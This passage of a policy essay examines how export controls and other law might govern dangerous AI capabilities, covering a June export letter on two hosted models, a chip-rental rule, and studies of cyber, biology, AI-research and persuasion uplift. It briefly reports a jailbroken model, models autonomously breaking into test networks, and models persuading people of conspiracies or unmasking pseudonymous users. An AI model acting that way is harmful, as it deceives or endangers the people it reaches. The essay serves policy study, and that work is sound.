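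Other powers might not have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers law behind them forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the dual-use list for items that officials have not yet classified. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images. A similar entry for AI models would at least show every developer which technical features worried the government.

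### No ruling from a court

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed it needed Fable 5 to run its own product and had a contractual right to use it, and that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their powers, as Legion did, or violated the Constitution.

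Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge answered that question or decided whether using a hosted model is an export. The encryption lawsuits of the 1990s also lost much of their force when the government changed its rules, but by then there had been years of argument and several rulings. The June order lasted less than three weeks, which is too short for almost any court to reach a decision.

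Congress learned a little more in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, because is-informed letters do not follow the same process as licence applications. That answer fits the military-intelligence rule better than section 4817, which has its own process.

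Asked about reports that Jassy had prompted the order, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, as the office that does such assessments. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but without the evaluation, outsiders cannot tell what officials thought the flaw was.

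Kessler also said developers were now aware that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models, when explaining what might happen to those that do not follow the voluntary review set up by the executive order of 2 June. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more direct, agreeing that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

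If that account is right, the letter was at least partly meant to pressure a company that had said no. It worked quickly, since Anthropic had a new classifier and a list of commitments within 18 days. But section 744.22 concerns the risk that an item might reach a foreign intelligence service. That risk is only loosely related to a developer's willingness to cooperate, because spies could still want to use a cooperative company's model.

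Michael cited the old encryption controls as a precedent. They are a precedent for controlling civilian software, but they applied to every exporter under published rules, and the government later dropped most of them.

### Renting chips: a control based on the customer

Five months after the letter, BIS published a rule about a different hosted service, the rental of computing power. American rules had stopped companies from shipping the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. Tang reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

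The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies covered by the rule. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A
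Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, while an American company's office in Shanghai does not.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one.

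The differences from the June letter are considerable.

| | June letter | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access it restricts | Every foreign person | Companies based in, or owned from, an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
| What they want to use | Two named AI models | Large amounts of computing power on advanced chips |
| Minimum amount | None | 12 million units, or about 760 H100s |
| What counts as the export | Any foreign person's access to the model | Shipping the chips, passing them on or changing their use |
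| How companies learn of it | A letter to one company | A published rule, with 60 days for comments |

BIS avoided the hardest question about the letter by attaching the control to the chips, which physically move. The licence covers the machine that will run a rented computing session, so nobody has to decide whether the session itself is an export. The rule combines a use test with a parameter test. The same chip needs no licence under this provision if its owner rents it to a German carmaker, but may need one if the customer is a Chinese AI company.

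One provision comes close to regulating the service itself. Data centres that were already selling significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue or "face future export restrictions", even if their chips arrived legally years ago. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

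The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, because they do not pose the same threat. The exemption depends on how customers use the chips, which a data centre can't easily verify without inspecting their work. The ownership test is easier to apply because companies have registrations, shareholders and accounts, although a determined buyer can conceal its ownership through a front company. An earlier chip rule, published in the Federal Register in January, required some licence applicants to list their remote users from China, Russia and several other places.

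A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. That would be of limited use for training one large model, which needs very fast links between chips, but could work well for running many copies of a finished model.

The November rule also formally removed the Diffusion Rule, including its list entry for model weights, which was never enforced. It did not replace that entry, and it does not cover the use of hosted American models. Under this rule, a Chinese company that can no longer rent 800 H100s in Malaysia could still pay an American provider to use a model trained on many thousands of H100s.

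## AI capabilities that no weapon category describes

The June letter named two models and the November rule covers chips, so neither identifies the abilities that make a general model dangerous. Much of the concern is about four abilities: finding software flaws, giving advice in biology, automating AI research, and watching or persuading large numbers of people. A model can do all of these by producing text and code, without any device or substance that a munitions list could describe.

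| Capability | Purpose test | Design test | Parameter test | Use test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Works if someone can check the owner's consent | Covers dedicated attack tools, probably not general models | Weak, because small models can do some of it | Covers break-ins, but only afterwards | Works well, but attackers and defenders get the same score |
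| Advice in biology | Clear in law, hard to prove from a user's questions | Covers tools built for weapons work, not general models | Partial, through a lower compute limit for biology models | Too late once a disease is spreading | Depends on whether testers use a computer or a laboratory |
| Automating AI research | Only lawful purposes to find | No listed item to refer to | Could count the computing power spent on research | No victim, buyer or border crossing | Can measure a speed-up, with wide errors |
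| Mass surveillance or persuasion | Depends on who does it and why | Covers spyware, not general models | Could count the people watched or reached | Works best | Measures skill fairly well, but not harm |

A bank's security team and a gang of thieves would both ask a model for ways into the bank's network. Current models have broken into a hardened test network without human help. A capability test can identify such models, but it can't distinguish between the two users. As with the hacking tools under export control, the only difference between them is the bank's consent. A provider can sometimes check for consent by asking customers to prove that they control the network they want to probe. Withholding the model from everyone would leave the bank's flaws open until someone found them another way.

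### How much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory

The Biological Weapons Convention clearly bans work whose purpose is to make biological weapons. But someone who asks a model how to grow a virus may be working on a vaccine, which governments want to continue. The British Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government and company funding for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen defences against biological threats.

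AI models surpassed most specialists on written tests some time ago. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models. It was much less clear whether a beginner could use such a model to do the physical work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model the recreation of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four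 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the control group. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little, but did not give them the skills of a virologist.

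In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested the common explanation that laboratory work depends on skill people can learn only by doing it. They went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records. One task required people to choose DNA fragments on a computer before joining them at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task, which suggested that the rest had failed at the bench work.

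The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 per cent. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This is a good reason not to assume the 2025 result applies to current models, but only a new trial with people could show how much more they help.

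Later evidence of AI's biological capabilities is stronger for computer-based tasks than for laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than beginners with only the internet. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of tasks that combine biology and programming, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. An older OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully, so beginners may not always need manual laboratory skills.

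In a later trial, the developer Reflection compared how much its Beam model and Kimi K3, which was already available, helped beginners plan the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small, that its result was not statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing a new model with an existing one is the right approach for a decision about release, but this trial was too weak to settle that decision.

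Experts also disagree about how much laboratory skill an attacker needs. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so attackers' inexperience offers poor protection. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold improvement. The upper end of the plausible range from 2025 is well below fivefold.

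A legal capability test would therefore give opposite answers depending on whether it used computer tasks or laboratory work. Many current models would count as dangerous on computer tasks, while the mid-2025 models tested in the laboratory would not have. The laboratory trial measured something closer to the actual harm, but it took eight weeks and its results appeared about six months later, after developers had released newer models.

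### Automated AI research

AI models do a growing share of the work of building better AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the effect. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal performance data, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

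The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

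In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result. This was a small pilot with one task, but random assignment makes it less likely that better researchers chose the better model.

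Automated AI research is the hardest of the four capabilities for weapons law because nobody is directly hurt when a model improves a training program. But faster research makes every other dangerous ability come sooner and leaves less time to test models or repair software before the next models arrive. If the pace doubles, officials who review a threshold once a year will face two years' worth of change at each review. People may also understand less about how a new model works if other models did most of the research.

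A purpose test would not restrict a company trying to make a better product, because that purpose is lawful. A design test depends on a listed item, and no control list has an entry for AI research. Drafters could write one, but an entry for software "specially designed" to help train models would cover a large share of the ordinary tools that AI engineers use. A use test would have little to apply to, because the developer runs its own model on its own computers, with no customer or foreign buyer. Export law would apply mainly if a foreign employee received controlled technology.

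Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the risk from automated AI research, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

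On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A company can adopt a threshold like this for itself and err on the side of caution. It would be very hard to enforce as a legal test, because a threshold of 2 is near the middle of a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and a lawyer could defend the claim that it had been met or that it had not.

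Better tests may not narrow the range. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now succeed about half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. Evaluators must pay people to do the same tasks for comparison, so each advance makes the next test slower and more expensive.

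### Persuasion and surveillance

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. However, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

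That extra training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. A compute threshold would therefore miss a small model built for propaganda, as it misses one built to detect warships.

Real elections are harder to influence. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points. These figures probably overstate how far a campaign could shift each voter, because the participants had agreed to talk to a model, whereas most voters can close the chat window. But a campaign could hold millions of conversations at very little cost.

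Models can also persuade people of false things. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans. Even with its normal safeguards, the model was about as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories. Providers can give that instruction to the models they host, but they can't stop a propagandist with an open-weight model from leaving it out.

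Surveillance benefits from a different skill, sorting through large amounts of text. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used models to link pseudonymous accounts to the people or other profiles behind them. At best, the models found 68 per cent of the true matches, with 90 per cent of their identifications correct. The best older method found almost none. A security service that collected millions of messages used to need people to read them, which limited how many citizens it could watch closely.

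A health ministry encouraging vaccination and a foreign agency discouraging voting may use the same model in much the same way. The law therefore has to regulate conduct, as the EU AI Act already does. The Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, whether or not the software is a weapon. Its main gap is the national security exemption, which excludes some government surveillance.

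### Defining a weapon by what it can do

Gupta and Reddie want to replace compute thresholds with a definition of AI weaponisation. Under their definition, a system counts as weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. It also counts if it gives one side a decisive advantage in conflict or makes any of these results materially easier. Because capability alone is enough, the definition covers a dangerous system before anyone has misused it, whatever its developer intended, as well as an ordinary model that a terrorist misuses.

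Gupta and Reddie name generating zero-day exploits as a weaponised capability. On a plain reading, this makes every strong coding model a weapon. They would exclude a large model put to benign uses if there is no credible way to misuse it, but a credible misuse is easy to describe for a model that writes exploits.

Their definition covers only harm that is immediate or achievable with "trivial modification", so it excludes a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can find military targets. A coding model needs no retraining to cause harm. If its safeguards are the only obstacle, removing them from published weights is probably a trivial modification.

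Whether that breadth is a problem depends on the label's consequences. A ban would outlaw tools that millions of programmers use. Gupta and Reddie propose a milder rule. Anyone who wants to deploy or export an advanced capability would have to show that it does not materially increase risk. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would design practical tests and run them on secure government computers. A chemistry test, for example, would check whether a model can propose a workable route to a toxic molecule, rather than merely describe a nerve agent.

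The definition has two advantages over a compute figure as a trigger for testing. It covers the small warship detector, and officials would have to argue about measured abilities before relaxing a control. But it resembles the "catch" in the American definition of "specially designed" without an adequate "release". A sensible release would exempt models that add nothing to what people can already download. Unless officials treat a research lead as a decisive advantage in conflict, the definition also leaves out most automated AI research, because the harm is neither immediate nor a trivial modification away.

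Publishing a model's weights does not change its classification, but nobody can enforce that classification by recalling the copies. Gupta and Reddie also propose using the test results to update chip controls. Those controls could slow people who need many chips to run a large published model, but would do little to slow people using a model that runs on a laptop.

### A general purpose criterion for AI

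Another approach would copy the chemical treaty more directly. A law could forbid anyone to use an AI system, or knowingly supply one, for listed harmful ends such as making biological weapons or entering computers without permission. It could also require the type and amount of access to fit a permitted purpose, much as the treaty does for chemicals. A water company testing its own pumps might need working exploits for a dozen programs, but a customer who requested thousands of exploits for other companies' systems would have to explain why.

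The advantage is that the law would apply to a new model or a new way of causing harm without an amendment, just as the chemical rule covered Novichok agents before anyone listed them. The law would also let a hospital and a weapons laboratory use the same model under different legal conditions.

Purpose is harder to establish for AI, however, because an intruder can break a plan into harmless-looking questions and spread them across several accounts. The clause would also need a threshold of seriousness so that prosecutors couldn't use it against minor crimes, as they used the chemical weapons statute in *Bond*.

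The EU AI Act ties duties to intended use for some systems. The provider largely defines that use through its instructions and marketing, so it could try to avoid responsibility with a sentence in its terms of service. The Act partly addresses this by shifting duties to a company that changes a system's purpose. For example, someone who turned a free general model into a high-risk product could take on the duties of a provider.

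Once a model's weights are public, the ban on harmful use would still apply to everyone who downloads them. But investigators would no longer have the provider's query records and would have to rely on evidence from outside the model, such as purchases or a break-in. Automated AI research would pass a test based on purpose at every stage, because improving AI is a permitted purpose unless the law excludes it.

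### Whether the model is the right target

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that a general model is a poor target for regulation. Hiring software and credit-scoring software both make decisions about people, so one rule on fairness can sensibly cover both. A general model may write a children's story, a legal contract and a computer program. These uses have different risks and share mostly technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, so rules about the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

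They also doubt that testing a model in isolation can predict harm, because harm depends on how people adapt and use the model. The laboratory trial supports this doubt, since models that did well in written exams gave beginners much less help with laboratory work. The cyber tests better support the opposite view, because an agent that breaks into a network by itself has completed the harmful task without depending on a user's skill.

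Wang and colleagues warn that companies can also design around technical rules. When European law restricted crops altered by one genetic technique, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be no safer. They would therefore allow technical triggers for AI only under three conditions:

- Rules about uses and consequences would be impractical.
- The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
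- The benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

Biological capabilities are the most likely to meet all three conditions, because an epidemic is very hard to reverse. Persuasion probably fails the first condition, since governments can regulate campaigns and platforms directly. Automated AI research clearly meets the first, because there is no harmful use to forbid, but people disagree sharply about whether it meets the second. The argument against regulating models is therefore weakest for automated AI research, which existing law handles worst.

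Their alternative is to trace the steps that lead to harm and strengthen the points where an attacker can still be stopped. For a biological weapon, that means screening orders for genetic material, licensing researchers and securing laboratories. Unlike restrictions on the model, these measures work equally well after its weights are public. This approach is less useful against hacking, where an attacker may need only a computer and a connection. The closest equivalent is fixing software flaws before an attacker exploits them.

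### What catch-all controls already cover

Catch-all controls are one argument against creating a new category, because officials can apply them without deciding whether a model is a weapon. Brockmann notes in a SIPRI analysis that export controls already cover transfers of algorithms, training data and models destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They can also apply to military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo.

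Other clauses are broader. Since 2021, EU governments have been able to require a licence for unlisted surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. American rules prohibit US persons, wherever they are, from knowingly supporting foreign weapons of mass destruction programmes or certain military-intelligence users without a licence. This prohibition can apply to services as well as shipments, so it is more likely to cover an engineer who helps such a customer use a hosted model.

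Together, these rules cover much of what governments fear from foreign armies and weapons programmes. They do much less about domestic criminals, because most of them apply only to exports or foreign customers. They also work better for a company that can investigate its few large customers than for one with millions of accounts.

Brockmann also notes that officials can use weapons treaties to decide which nuclear, chemical and biological uses to refuse, but governments have no comparable agreement on military AI. SIPRI therefore suggests extending military end-use controls to high-risk destinations and users, including cases where AI might contribute to grave human rights abuses. That would help with surveillance, but not with research that a company does for itself in its own country.

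Published models are the largest gap in export controls, because the public-domain exemption lets a foreign laboratory download an open-weight model without anyone applying for a licence. The US prohibition on supporting weapons work could still apply if a US engineer knowingly helped that laboratory adapt the model for such work.

### Duties on the developer

A rule can also apply to the company. Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They suggested that duties might begin when a company spends a certain amount, perhaps $1 billion a year, on AI research and development. Officials can check a budget more easily than a capability. A company above that threshold would have to manage risks across all its models, including those it never releases.

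This approach is the most promising one for automated AI research, because the important activity happens inside the company. California's SB 53 partly follows it by requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state summaries of their assessments. But the law defines catastrophe by mass casualties or very large losses from specified kinds of incident, so a developer would not have to report a doubling of its research speed alone as an incident.

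Through METR's work at Anthropic, outsiders learned about an acceleration that they would not have seen as clearly from public models alone. But the study required Anthropic's agreement, and Anthropic decided which evidence to redact. A law could give inspectors a right to the data and let them report secret findings to officials, as the OPCW's inspectors do without publishing a chemical company's trade secrets.

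The main objection is that dangerous work can happen outside large companies. A small group with modest funds could train a persuasive model or fine-tune a published one, and a foreign developer may ignore the law. For open-weight models, developers' duties matter most before release, when they can still test the model and decide to keep it private.

### Asking a court to block a model

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough".

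A court order would fix several faults in the June letter. Officials would have to present evidence, the developer could answer it, and a judge would give reasons that other developers could study. The order might also survive a free-speech challenge better than the old encryption licences, which lacked court review.

The requirement that harm be "imminent" would make it hard for the government to persuade a judge to block a model. For hacking, the government could show the judge a model breaking into realistic networks, although the developer would reply that those networks had no defenders. For biology, the public trials would not come close to proving an imminent catastrophe. For automated AI research, the government might never meet the standard, because the model would speed up research and the harm would come through later models that do not yet exist.

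Congress could lower the standard to a substantial risk and allow a short hold while the court examines the evidence. That would make mistakes more likely, but a mistaken two-week delay does much less harm than a mistaken ban. For an open-weight model, the hold would have to begin before publication, because a later order could remove only the developer's own copy. Officials would therefore need advance notice of the release and access to the model.
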